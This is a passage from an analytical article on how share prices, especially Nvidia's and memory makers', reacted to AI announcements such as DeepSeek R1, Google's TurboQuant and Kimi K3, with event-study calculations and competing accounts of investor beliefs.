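where *R*_it is the return on share *i* on day *t* and *R*_mt is the return on a market index. *β*_i measures the share's sensitivity to the market, *α*_i is its average daily drift, and *ε*_it is the part that the market does not explain. Researchers estimate *α* and *β* from an earlier period, the estimation window, which ends before the event so that the event cannot influence them. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one:

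AR_it = R_it − (α_i + β_i × R_mt).

The event window is the set of days over which the researcher looks for a reaction. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns on those days.

Assume that Nvidia's *β* was 2, so that its shares usually moved 2% for each 1% move in the market, and that its daily drift was zero. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% on 27 January, so Nvidia's expected return was −3.0% and its abnormal return was

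−17.0% − (2 × −1.5%) = −14.0%.

On this calculation, about $485 billion of the $589 billion loss was specific to Nvidia. The choice of *β* matters little, because a value of 1.5 gives an Nvidia-specific return of −14.75% and 2.5 gives −13.25%.

The choice of index matters more, because Nvidia was a large part of the S&P 500. If Nvidia made up 6.5% of the index, its fall accounted for 1.1 percentage points of the day's 1.5% decline, and the other companies together fell only about 0.4%. Using that 0.4% decline as the market return gives Nvidia an expected return of −0.8% and an abnormal return of −16.2%, or about $560 billion. This adjustment is incomplete, because the same news also hurt Broadcom, Vistra and others in the index.

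The same problem makes unaffected companies appear to have gained. A company with a *β* of 1 whose share price did not change on 27 January has an abnormal return of +1.5%.

Researchers then test whether the abnormal return is larger than the share's usual fluctuations. If Nvidia's abnormal return typically varied by about 3 percentage points a day, a 14-point drop was nearly five times that and very unlikely to be chance. The test cannot identify what caused the drop. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) lists other news facing investors that Monday, including Trump's threat on Sunday to impose tariffs on Colombia, a Federal Reserve meeting later in the week, and upcoming results from Meta and Microsoft. Those events would probably have affected many kinds of companies, but the losses on 27 January were concentrated among suppliers of chips, power and data-centre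 equipment.

The choice of event date is also a matter of judgement. A researcher who looked only at the first three trading days after R1's release would miss the fall. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of share returns around 29 AI model releases, therefore lists R1 twice, on 20 January for the release and on 27 January for the market's recognition of it. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also dates the public reaction to 27 January, but partly because the market fell that day.

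### Formal studies of the episode

*Open-source generative AI and firm value* (Zhao, 2026), the largest study of American companies, looks at users of AI. It found that companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure. Zhao's 2025 draft covers 3,474 companies, of which 733 had mentioned generative AI at least once on their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. The event window runs from 21 to 28 January, and the expected returns come from a three-factor model, which adjusts for the performance of the market, of small companies relative to large ones, and of cheaply valued companies relative to expensive ones. These adjustments were useful because on 27 January large companies with low valuations rose 1.7% while large growth companies fell 3.1%.

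The window includes the Stargate rally, which could have lifted some AI users' shares for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek. But Zhao found a similar result for 24 to 28 January alone. The gains did not reverse over the next month, and they were larger at companies that had trouble raising money or more reason to protect confidential data. Such companies would benefit most from a free model they could run on their own machines, which suggests that part of the gain came from DeepSeek's open weights and not only from its low training cost.

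Zhao converts the 1.2% into a gain of about $200 billion by applying it to the combined value of the 733 companies. This probably overstates the total, because the 1.2% average counts every company equally, and the effect was stronger among smaller companies, while large ones hold most of the market value. The statistical tests are also less decisive than thousands of observations would suggest, because all the companies reacted to the same news on the same six days.

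Zhao examined AI providers and their hardware suppliers as a group and found an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Those that had discussed generative AI before the event did worse than the others. The average loss is much smaller than Nvidia's partly because the group includes Apple and Meta, along with many computer and electronics companies that had little to do with AI.

*Silicon Disruption* (2025) also found a significant negative reaction among American semiconductor shares, stronger at specialised companies than at larger ones. Alkhairi (2026) studied 11 of the largest American technology companies from ten trading days before the release to ten after. That window also includes the inauguration, the Stargate announcement and several companies' quarterly results, so it is poorly suited to isolating R1's effect.

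In China, companies that supply computing power gained. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, applied the market model to 152 companies listed in mainland China. Li estimated their usual returns from the 120 trading days ending 20 days before the release.

| Study | Companies | Event window | Average cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | 733 American companies exposed to generative AI | 21 to 28 January | +1.2%, relative to less exposed companies |
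| Zhao | American AI providers and hardware suppliers | 21 to 28 January | −4.6% |
| Li | 38 Chinese suppliers of computing power | Release to 10 trading days later | +15.1% |
| Li | 99 Chinese companies that apply AI | Release to 10 trading days later | +4.9% |

After 20 trading days, the computing-power companies were up 28.7% and the companies that apply AI were down 1.4%. Li suggests that China still had far less computing power than it needed, so a cheaper model did not threaten suppliers of computing power.

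Li's results are less certain than they appear. The tables count each company once for every day in the window, which turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations and makes the results look about three times as statistically strong as they would with one observation per company. The results also changed when Li replaced an index of 300 large companies with one of 1,000 smaller ones. The whole sample's average ten-day gain fell from 5.9% to 1.1%, and its 20-day gain of 3.6% became a 4.2% loss. Li nevertheless describes the findings as robust. If the ten-day estimate for computing-power companies fell by the same amount, they would still have gained about 10%.

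### What analysts said

On the day of the sell-off, several analysts thought chip demand could fall. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's method "could mean less demand for chips", along with fewer power plants and large data centres. He added that it could make AI more accessible and lead to many useful applications. Carew and colleagues quote both points, but Tom's Hardware repeats only the first.

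David Morrison of the broker Trade Nation told AFP that cheap Chinese models had forced investors to reconsider capital expenditure and share valuations. Deutsche Bank wrote that investors were questioning whether past AI investments had been efficient and whether planned ones would happen. It also warned that chipmakers might not keep their very high profit margins if demand weakened. With lower margins, Nvidia's profit could fall even if it sold as many chips as before.

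Others expected demand to hold up. Morningstar's Brian Colello doubted that cloud companies and AI developers would pause their plans, because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Even if more efficient models let them do more with each chip, he thought they would still buy all the chips they could. Colello kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. The shares were about 10% above that estimate on Friday and about 9% below it on Monday night.

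His colleague Dan Romanoff kept his estimates for Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet unchanged, and expected cheaper models to help their cloud businesses in the long run. Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work and pointed out that inference "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs", an argument that clearly served its own interests.

Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush was unsure about DeepSeek's claim and expected many people to question which chips DeepSeek had used. Such doubt was a weaker reason to keep buying Nvidia than Colello's, because it would no longer hold if the claim proved true.

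Confino (2025) reported in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* that by Tuesday, many on Wall Street thought the reaction was "overdone". MarketWatch found that on the morning of 31 January, 61 of 67 analysts still rated Nvidia's shares a buy and none recommended selling. Emanuel found this near-unanimity suspicious and compared asking industry experts about chip demand to asking a barber whether you need a haircut.

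### Nvidia's recovery

Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on Tuesday 28 January, recovering less than half of the loss, because a share that falls 17% must rise about 20% to return to its old price. By 20 February, Nvidia was at about $140, within 2% of its close on 24 January.

Other news then drove Nvidia's share price. In early April, Trump announced tariffs on imports from most countries, which sent shares down around the world and Nvidia's below $100. Later that month, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China and expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion as a result. Its shares recovered in May as the United States and China lowered their tariffs on each other and Nvidia reported strong sales.

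Nvidia's shares returned to their 24 January closing price on 9 June 2025, about four and a half months later. Tariffs and export rules explain much of the delay, since the shares had nearly recovered within four weeks of the DeepSeek sell-off. In November, *Shorting NVIDIA Stock* (Smith, 2025) noted a price of $188.15, almost a third above the level before the sell-off.

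## The 2026 reactions to memory compression and Kimi K3

Two announcements in 2026 reminded investors of the DeepSeek sell-off. In March, Google publicised a way to run language models with less memory, and memory makers' shares fell. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and chip shares fell around the world. Google's method does not reduce training costs, and Moonshot did not claim that its model was unusually cheap to train.

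### How TurboQuant works

*TurboQuant*, a post on Google's research blog (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 24 March 2026), described a method for compressing the key-value cache, the numbers that a language model stores about earlier tokens. The cache shares the fast memory beside the processor with the model's parameters. When that memory is full, the processor can't serve more users, even if it has computing capacity to spare.

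TurboQuant stores each number in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 3-bit number only eight, so the eight have to be well chosen. Older methods usually divide the cache into small blocks and store scaling constants for each one, which adds one or two bits per number and cancels part of the saving. TurboQuant first rotates each list of numbers at random. The rotation spreads any unusually large values across the whole list, and the numbers then follow nearly the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the original data. The software can therefore round them to values calculated in advance, with no constants for each block. TurboQuant uses one of the available bits to record the direction of the remaining error, which removes a systematic bias from the model's comparisons between tokens.

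*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the post, proves that with *b* bits per number, the expected squared error of the basic rounding step is at most about 2.7/4^b, as a share of the squared length of the list. It also proves that no method can guarantee less than 1/4^b. Each extra bit therefore cuts the limit to a quarter, and even a perfect method could save only about 0.7 bits more per number at the same error. Investors thus had little reason to fear further sixfold savings from better rounding, though developers can also shrink the cache by storing fewer numbers, as DeepSeek did.

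Google reported that the cache shrank "by a factor of at least 6x" but did not say what precision it was compared with. A 3-bit cache is only 5.3 times smaller than the usual 16-bit one. A sixfold reduction from 16 bits would take about 2.7 bits per number, and Zandieh and colleagues found no loss of quality at 3.5 bits but a slight loss at 2.5. The eightfold speed-up in Google's post applies to one step of the attention calculation and compares 4-bit numbers with 32-bit ones.

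The saving also depends on how much a company already compressed its cache. Cache compression predates TurboQuant, and Google compared TurboQuant with KIVI, a method from 2024. A company that already stored its cache at 4 bits would save only a quarter of that memory by moving to 3 bits.

### How much memory the method could save

Suppose the accelerators in a server hold 600 gigabytes of parameters and 400 gigabytes of cache. Sixfold compression reduces the cache to 67 gigabytes and the total to 667, a cut of one third. If servers like this account for half the memory AI companies buy, and AI companies buy half of all memory, total demand for memory falls by about 8%.

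Those shares are assumptions, but any realistic ones would give a cut far smaller than sixfold. TurboQuant does not shrink the parameters or reduce the memory needed for training. Quartz also reported that the method was still a laboratory development and not widely used. The effect on hyperscalers' total spending would be smaller still, because memory is only part of what they buy for a data centre.

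The server's owner could also keep all 1,000 gigabytes and use them to hold six times as many conversations at once. An owner with customers waiting would probably do that and buy as much memory as before. An owner without enough customers to fill the memory could postpone the next order.

### The fall in memory shares

Memory shares fell in the United States on each of the two days after Google's post, and the selling spread to Asia on the second day. The Next Web's *Google’s new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026) and Benzinga's *Memory Stocks Slide As Google's New AI Efficiency Breakthrough* (2026) give different losses for the first day, probably because prices moved during the session. The table's figures for the second day come from Quartz and from Catenaa's *Memory Chip Losses Deepen As Google Publicized Breakthrough* (2026).

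| Company | 25 March | 26 March |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | −3.0% to −3.5% | At least −5% |
| SanDisk | −3.2% to −5.7% | At least −5% |
| Western Digital | −1.3% to −4.7% | At least −5% |
| SK Hynix | | About −6% |
| Samsung | | −5% to −6% |
| Kioxia | | Almost −6% |

SanDisk and Kioxia make flash memory and Western Digital makes hard disks, both used mainly for long-term storage. A key-value cache is usually kept in the faster memory that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Some operators move idle caches to flash drives, so compression could also reduce demand for SanDisk's and Kioxia's products, but the similar falls in share prices suggest that many investors sold storage and memory companies as a group.

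Zandieh and colleagues had published the method in April 2025, 11 months before the sell-off. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure had also been public for a month before Nvidia's shares fell. In both cases, share prices moved when the finding reached a wide audience.

Memory shares had been rising before Google's post. Shortages had driven up chip prices and profits, and Catenaa reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had both gained more than 50% in 2026 by 25 March. A share that rises 50% and then falls 6% is still up 41%. Ben Barringer of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot called TurboQuant "evolutionary, not revolutionary" and thought shareholders were taking profits after the rise.

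Investors were also nervous about the wider market. The VIX index, which measures how much investors expect American shares to fluctuate, closed above 28 in late March, a level it did not reach again until November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). The percentages in the table are raw price changes, so some of the decline may have had nothing to do with Google.

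Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, called TurboQuant "Google's DeepSeek" and saw much more room to make inference efficient. Andrew Rocha of Wells Fargo said that wide adoption would quickly raise the question of how much memory the industry needed. But he expected demand to stay strong because earlier compression methods had not fundamentally changed how much memory companies bought. Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis expected that removing a bottleneck would help developers build more powerful models, which would then need better hardware.

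### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek R1

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, and Moonshot promised to publish them within two weeks. K3 ranked third on a composite of capability tests run by the research firm Artificial Analysis. Gordon (2026) writes in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months.

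Taboga compared share prices around the releases of R1 and K3. For R1, he measured the change from the close of trading on 24 January 2025 to the close on 27 January, because prices moved only after people had used and analysed the model. For K3, he found an almost immediate reaction and used the closes of 15 and 17 July 2026.

| Index or company | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
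| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about the cost of producing AI, which mattered most to Nvidia and other suppliers of computing. Investors learned from K3 that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices, which mainly threatened other companies selling such models.

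K3's prices support this reading. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half of OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, OpenAI's o1-preview had cost 27 times as much as R1. K3 also used many tokens, so running the Artificial Analysis tests on it cost 3.8 times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 3.4 times as much as on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both slightly weaker models. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, at about half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol.

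Z.ai and MiniMax were directly exposed to competition from K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared, and MiniMax's M3 had been the only open model that could take images and video as input. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they earn most of their money from other businesses. If selling models made up 5% of a company's value and that business lost 35% of its value, the whole company would lose less than 2%.

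Meta's shares also fit this pattern. In January 2025, Meta could expect to save money on compute, and its shares rose. K3 offered no comparable saving and competed with Meta's own models. Futures tied to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%, respectively, though they traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can distort prices.

### How far the comparison can go

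Taboga does not claim that either model caused the price changes in his table. Companies were reporting quarterly results in both windows, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares in general as the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. He warns that the models' effects could have been larger than the losses he reports, because good news at the same time could have offset some of the damage.

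The windows also differ in length, with one trading day for R1 and two for K3, so the similar index losses represent a slower fall in July. Adjusting for the market removes most of Nvidia's loss in July. If its shares usually move twice as much as the S&P 500, as in the earlier calculation, its expected return in July was −3.0% and its abnormal return was −1.6%, compared with −14.0% after R1. A move of 1.6 percentage points in two days is ordinary for Nvidia. Z.ai's 35% loss is too large for a similar adjustment to remove.

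Other news could explain much of the general decline in July. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* lists K3 as one of several triggers, along with the war, worries about interest rates, and disappointing results from Netflix and TSMC. Gordon reports that TSMC's quarterly operating profit jumped 77%, yet its shares fell 7% on 17 July, which suggests that investors had hoped for even more. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the semiconductor index lost 20.6% in July, and Taboga's two days account for only about a quarter of that.

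Some investors did treat K3 as news about compute. Ji and Pedone wrote in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the market was digesting how a Chinese developer had achieved such results with less computing power than American companies used. That would be closer to the reaction to R1. But Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told them that K3 "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of compute. The model is so large that running it well takes Nvidia server racks costing $4 million to $6 million each.

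A new competitor can also reduce chip demand even if it uses no less compute. If K3 forces OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices, they earn less on each request and may struggle to pay for the capacity they have ordered. Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data expected this pressure on prices and thought K3 could be a bigger shock than DeepSeek because companies had built so much more since then. Torsten Slok of Apollo had warned that price competition from open models could leave the hyperscalers waiting too long for a return on about $700 billion of annual spending.

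Taboga's distinction is therefore better at explaining which companies lost the most than why Nvidia fell. Nvidia could have fallen because investors worried about developers' income, because chip shares were selling off more widely, or both.

### Cheaper models that had less effect

DeepSeek released V4, the successor to V3, in April 2026. By July it cost $0.87 per million output tokens, about a seventeenth of K3's price, and it could run on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. For both reasons, an investor worried about Nvidia had more to fear from V4 than from K3. Gordon writes only that V4 "didn't shock markets quite as much as its predecessor", which does not rule out a large fall, but any fall in chip shares had been reversed by 3 June, when the semiconductor index reached a record.

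Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 in mid-June. It was much cheaper to use than K3 and scored about five points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. The semiconductor index closed at a record high on 22 June, about a week later. Chip shares should have fallen if investors had believed that every cheap, capable model reduces demand for accelerators. Other good news could have outweighed a small negative effect from GLM-5.2, but chip shares did not fall as they had in January 2025.

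These cases matter because the famous sell-offs are a biased sample. When share prices plunge, journalists look for an explanation, and they can often point to a recent AI release. They seldom write about a cheap model on a day when chip shares rise. Someone who studied only R1, TurboQuant and K3 would conclude that efficiency news reliably lowers chip companies' share prices.

### Larger falls without efficiency news

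The semiconductor index fell further on two days in 2026 than it had on 27 January 2025. Reports attributed these falls to disappointing sales and fear of regulation, not to a cheaper model or a new method.

| Date | Semiconductor index | Main explanations in the press | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | −9.1% | DeepSeek's reported costs | Taboga |
| 5 June 2026 | −10.3% | Broadcom's sales, interest rates | Tuoi Tre News |
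| 22 October 2026 | −6.7% | Doubts about returns on AI spending | EconoTimes |
| 5 November 2026 | −12.25% | Possible limits on building data centres | International Business Times |
| 4 December 2026 | −7.0% during trading | OpenAI's revenue, a late Nvidia filing | 财报翻译机 |

Broadcom designs custom AI chips for other companies, and its quarterly report in early June showed less demand for them than investors had hoped. The next day, strong employment figures raised fears of higher interest rates, which reduce the present value of distant profits. *Chip slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026), a Reuters report published by Tuoi Tre News, gives losses of about 6% for Nvidia, 13% for Micron and 17% for Marvell on 5 June. The index lost 12% over two days but had set a new record by 22 June.

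In September, memory shares fell because AI developers might choose to slow down. Over a weekend, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. On the morning of Monday 14 September, Micron and SanDisk were down about 6% and SK Hynix 7%, according to *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026). These losses were about as large as those after Google's post on TurboQuant.

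Documents for OpenAI's investors reportedly showed annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of September, some $20 billion less than outsiders had expected. The news unsettled chip investors on 8 October, when Nvidia lost 2.9%, AMD 3.9% and Broadcom 4.4%, according to *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (郑, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. All three had agreements to supply OpenAI, and Nvidia was also a shareholder. If OpenAI earned less, it might buy fewer chips, however efficient its models were. Some of the fall also reversed recent gains, since Broadcom had risen 9.6% in the previous few days.

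The selling continued as companies reported their results. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) attributes the fall in chip shares on 22 October to doubts about the payoff from AI investment. It also reports that Meta had raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion, so investors were selling chip shares while a large customer planned to spend more. On 30 October, Intel lost more than a quarter of its value after forecasting weak sales. Intel blamed much of the expected slump in personal computers on expensive memory, according to Morningstar's *Semiconductor Stocks Fall as Intel Earnings Trigger Broad Tech Selloff* (2026).

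The worst day came on 5 November, when investors feared that the Democrats' victories in the congressional elections would lead to tighter limits on data-centre construction. International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) reports that the index fell 12.25%, and Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost a record $2.9 trillion in value. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the new American data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

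A limit on data centre construction reduces chip sales even if demand for AI keeps growing, because customers have nowhere to install the chips. Owners of working data centres could then charge higher rents. Yet shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, were down 12% and 15% during the day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Both companies relied on borrowing to expand, interest rates had risen over the summer, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

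A week later, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive with immediate effect (Mills, 2026, *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein halved its target for Nvidia's share price. The shares dropped 13% when trading opened, then recovered much of the loss, according to CNA's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026). The news aggregator AiSeek put the closing loss at 4.3% in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (2026).

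Nvidia fell 25% in November, while Broadcom fell less than 1%. By Ehsan's figures, the semiconductor index lost 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen more than 10% in two consecutive months. It was still up 33% since the start of the year.

The index fell about 7% again during trading on 4 December, according to *OpenAI营收不达标带崩芯片股，AI行业要降温了吗？* (财报翻译机, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance. The article attributes the fall to a delay in Nvidia's quarterly filing. It also puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November at $50 billion, about 20% below the company's target. If that figure and Yicai's are both right, OpenAI's revenue had not grown in two months.

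## What the price moves reveal about investors' beliefs

Journalists explained each of these falls within hours, often by quoting a few analysts. The beliefs of investors in general are harder to establish, because very different beliefs can produce the same fall in price. Some investors may have had no view about compute and sold because others were selling.

### Four accounts of the sell-offs

The earlier example of a tenfold saving included two forecasts. Efficiency cuts chip orders in the fixed-demand account and raises them in the growing-demand account. In a profit-shifting account, efficiency moves earnings from some companies to others, with little effect on the total. In an attention account, investors respond to a story's popularity and to each other's trades.

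| Account | When prices move | Who loses and who gains | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demand | When a credible saving becomes public | Sellers of chips and power lose, buyers of compute gain | No recovery unless the saving proves false |
| Growing demand | When a credible saving becomes public | Sellers of chips and power gain | The gains last |
| Profit-shifting | When a cheaper competitor appears | Its competitors lose, their customers gain | No recovery, but little change in total value |
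| Attention | When the story reaches a wide audience | Most shares that investors associate with AI lose | Recovery within days or weeks |

The pattern of losses on 27 January 2025 best fits a belief that the amount of AI work is fixed, since shares in chip designers and power producers fell while Meta and Apple rose. The size and timing of the price moves fit less well. If the amount of work were fixed, a surprise tenfold saving would cut compute demand by 90%, but Nvidia lost only 17%. DeepSeek had also published its cost figure a month earlier, and Nvidia regained nearly all of its loss within four weeks although nobody had shown the figure to be false.

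The idea that demand will grow predicts the opposite of what happened that day, though it fits ordinary weeks better. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that the American shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by 1.7 percentage points from the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, or by 0.9 points after adjusting for factors such as company size. But most of those releases were news about capability, so they are weak evidence of how investors judge a saving in compute alone.

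Taboga favours a version of the profit-shifting account. He argues that customers also want a model built into software they already use, from a supplier they trust with their data, so large companies can keep customers even when an equally good model is free. This helps explain why Z.ai lost 35% of its value after Kimi K3 and Alibaba lost less than 1%. It explains the price moves of January 2025 less well. Moving profits from AI developers to their customers would not reduce the electricity that data centres need, yet Vistra fell further than Nvidia. Total share value did not stay constant either. The world share index in Taboga's data fell 0.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

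The attention account explains the timing, both in January 2025 and after Google's post on TurboQuant. But investors did not sell everything connected with AI. According to Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025), Meta's shares closed 6.1% above their previous Friday's level on the Thursday after the sell-off. Perhaps investors sold when the news caught their attention, and chose which shares to sell based on their beliefs about compute.

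### What a 17% fall implies about elasticity

Suppose Nvidia's value moves in proportion to total compute demand. With the price of compute unchanged, that demand is proportional to A^(ε−1), where *A* is efficiency and *ε* the price elasticity. If investors learned of a surprise tenfold gain and Nvidia's value fell by 17%, then

10^(ε−1) = 0.83, so ε = 1 + log₁₀ 0.83 ≈ 0.92.

An investor with this belief expects customers to use 8.3 times as much AI, which is not quite enough to offset the tenfold saving.

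Another investor might think there is a 25% chance that the elasticity is 0.5 and a 75% chance that it is 1. In the bad case compute demand falls to 31.6% of its old level, and otherwise it does not change. The expected level is

0.25 × 0.316 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.83,

which is the same 17% fall. Colello (2025), in *Nvidia*, held a view of this second kind. He called a pause in cloud companies' plans "a risk that bears watching".

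The two investors would react differently to later news. If new spending plans convinced the second investor that the bad case would not happen, Nvidia's shares would regain the whole loss. The first investor, who expected a small decline, would need evidence of much stronger demand to value the shares as highly as before. Nvidia's shares recovered in February 2025 as its customers confirmed or raised their budgets, which looks more like the second investor's reaction.

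A later rise in the share price does not prove that the sell-off was a mistake. Insurance Journal (2026) reported a year afterwards that Nvidia's shares had gained 58% since the fall, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the response a "massive overreaction". But a share that carries a 25% risk of a bad outcome should rise when that outcome does not happen, even if investors had judged the risk correctly.

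Beliefs unrelated to elasticity can produce the same price. Starting from illustrative figures, each change in the table lowers the value of a share by about 17%.

| What investors change their minds about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity, given a surprise tenfold gain | 1 | 0.92 |
| Chance that the elasticity is 0.5 and not 1 | 0% | 25% |
| Profit margin, with the same sales | 55% | 46% |
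| Discount rate, with constant profits | 10% | 12% |
| Discount rate, with profits growing 6% a year | 10% | 10.8% |

The last row matters most for a company like Nvidia. When investors expect a company to grow for many years, a small increase in the return they demand for bearing risk lowers its share price a lot. Axios wrote that small changes to the growth and discount rates in a valuation model could easily remove a trillion dollars from Nvidia's value.

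Some investors also had to sell regardless of what they believed. A fund that promises twice Nvidia's daily return must hold $2 of exposure for every $1 of assets. The largest such fund, run by GraniteShares, had $5.3 billion of assets on the Friday before the sell-off, according to a Reuters report by McGee. After a 17% fall in Nvidia's shares, its assets would be $3.5 billion and its exposure $8.8 billion. It would then have to sell $1.8 billion of exposure to restore the two-to-one ratio. BNN Bloomberg's *Triple-Levered Nvidia Traders Are Gutpunched by 52% One-Day Loss* (2025) describes a London fund that tripled Nvidia's returns, but it had only $172 million in assets.

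Nvidia was still worth about $2.9 trillion after the fall, so these forced sales probably explain little of the drop. New buyers of the fund also offset them. In a second report, McGee quoted GraniteShares' chief executive as saying that about $1 billion had flowed into the fund, enough to require $2 billion of purchases. Investors who had borrowed to buy Nvidia shares may also have had to sell, but the amounts are unknown.

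These explanations can't be told apart from Nvidia's share price alone, but other companies' share prices help. Vistra, a power producer, fell, which lower profit margins at Nvidia would not explain. Meta rose, although a general rise in the discount rate would have hurt it and other growing companies. Together, these moves suggest that investors either expected lower compute demand or were selling the shares that had gained most from the data-centre boom. The second possibility is hard to rule out because the shares that depended most on data centres had also risen a great deal in 2024.

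### The week between the release and the reaction

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and investors may have needed a week to learn what it meant. V3's low cost matters more to Nvidia if R1, which was built on V3, can match OpenAI's o1, and people had to use R1 to find out whether it could. More than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app over the weekend before the sell-off, according to Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*.

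That article suggests a different explanation, that someone had tipped off traders about Trump's plans for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which he announced later on 27 January. TSMC's shares fell 12% that day, and neither TSMC nor Nvidia fell sharply again after the announcement. The author admits that he cannot prove the theory. It also doesn't easily explain why Apple, which relies on TSMC for its processors, gained 3.3%, or why AMD, another TSMC customer, fell by only 6%.

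*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (September 2026) gives the most detailed record of attention to DeepSeek. The study tracked posts containing "deepseek" or "deep seek" between 1 January and 1 March 2025 among 17 groups of users on the social network Bluesky, 11 from academic fields and six with an interest in AI. Such posts increased slightly soon after 20 January among AI researchers, people interested in AI generally, computer scientists and engineers. The other groups rarely mentioned DeepSeek until 27 January.

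The study then separates users who started posting after seeing posts by people they followed from those who reacted to news from elsewhere. To estimate the effect of outside news, it compares how often users who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek joined in on 27 January with the rate in a quiet period.

| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Outside influence on 27 January, relative to a quiet period | Spreading within the group |
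|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer scientists | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economists | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Sociologists and anthropologists | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |

The last column is like the reproduction number of an infection, in that a topic with a value above 1 can spread from user to user without further news. The economists' value was close to 1, so their discussion depended heavily on what they learned from outside their network. AI researchers had the smallest jump of any group with a reliable estimate, because many of them were already discussing DeepSeek. If investors were more like the economists than the researchers, most of them first took notice of DeepSeek on about 27 January.

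The study cannot show that this attention caused the sell-off. In nearly all groups with reliable data, the share of users who had posted in the previous 24 hours peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January. The busiest 24 hours therefore began around the middle of that day, when Nvidia's shares were already falling, and many people were probably posting about the fall. Bluesky's users are also a poor stand-in for fund managers, who may have discussed DeepSeek privately much earlier.

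Trading in leveraged funds doesn't look much like a crowd following a story either. McGee reports that investors withdrew $1.8 billion from leveraged technology funds in the week before the sell-off, the second-largest weekly outflow on record. About $400 million of that was exposure to Nvidia, whose price was rising at the time. They bought after the fall, when the news was worst, so other investors must have driven the price down.

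### Analysts' forecasts after 27 January

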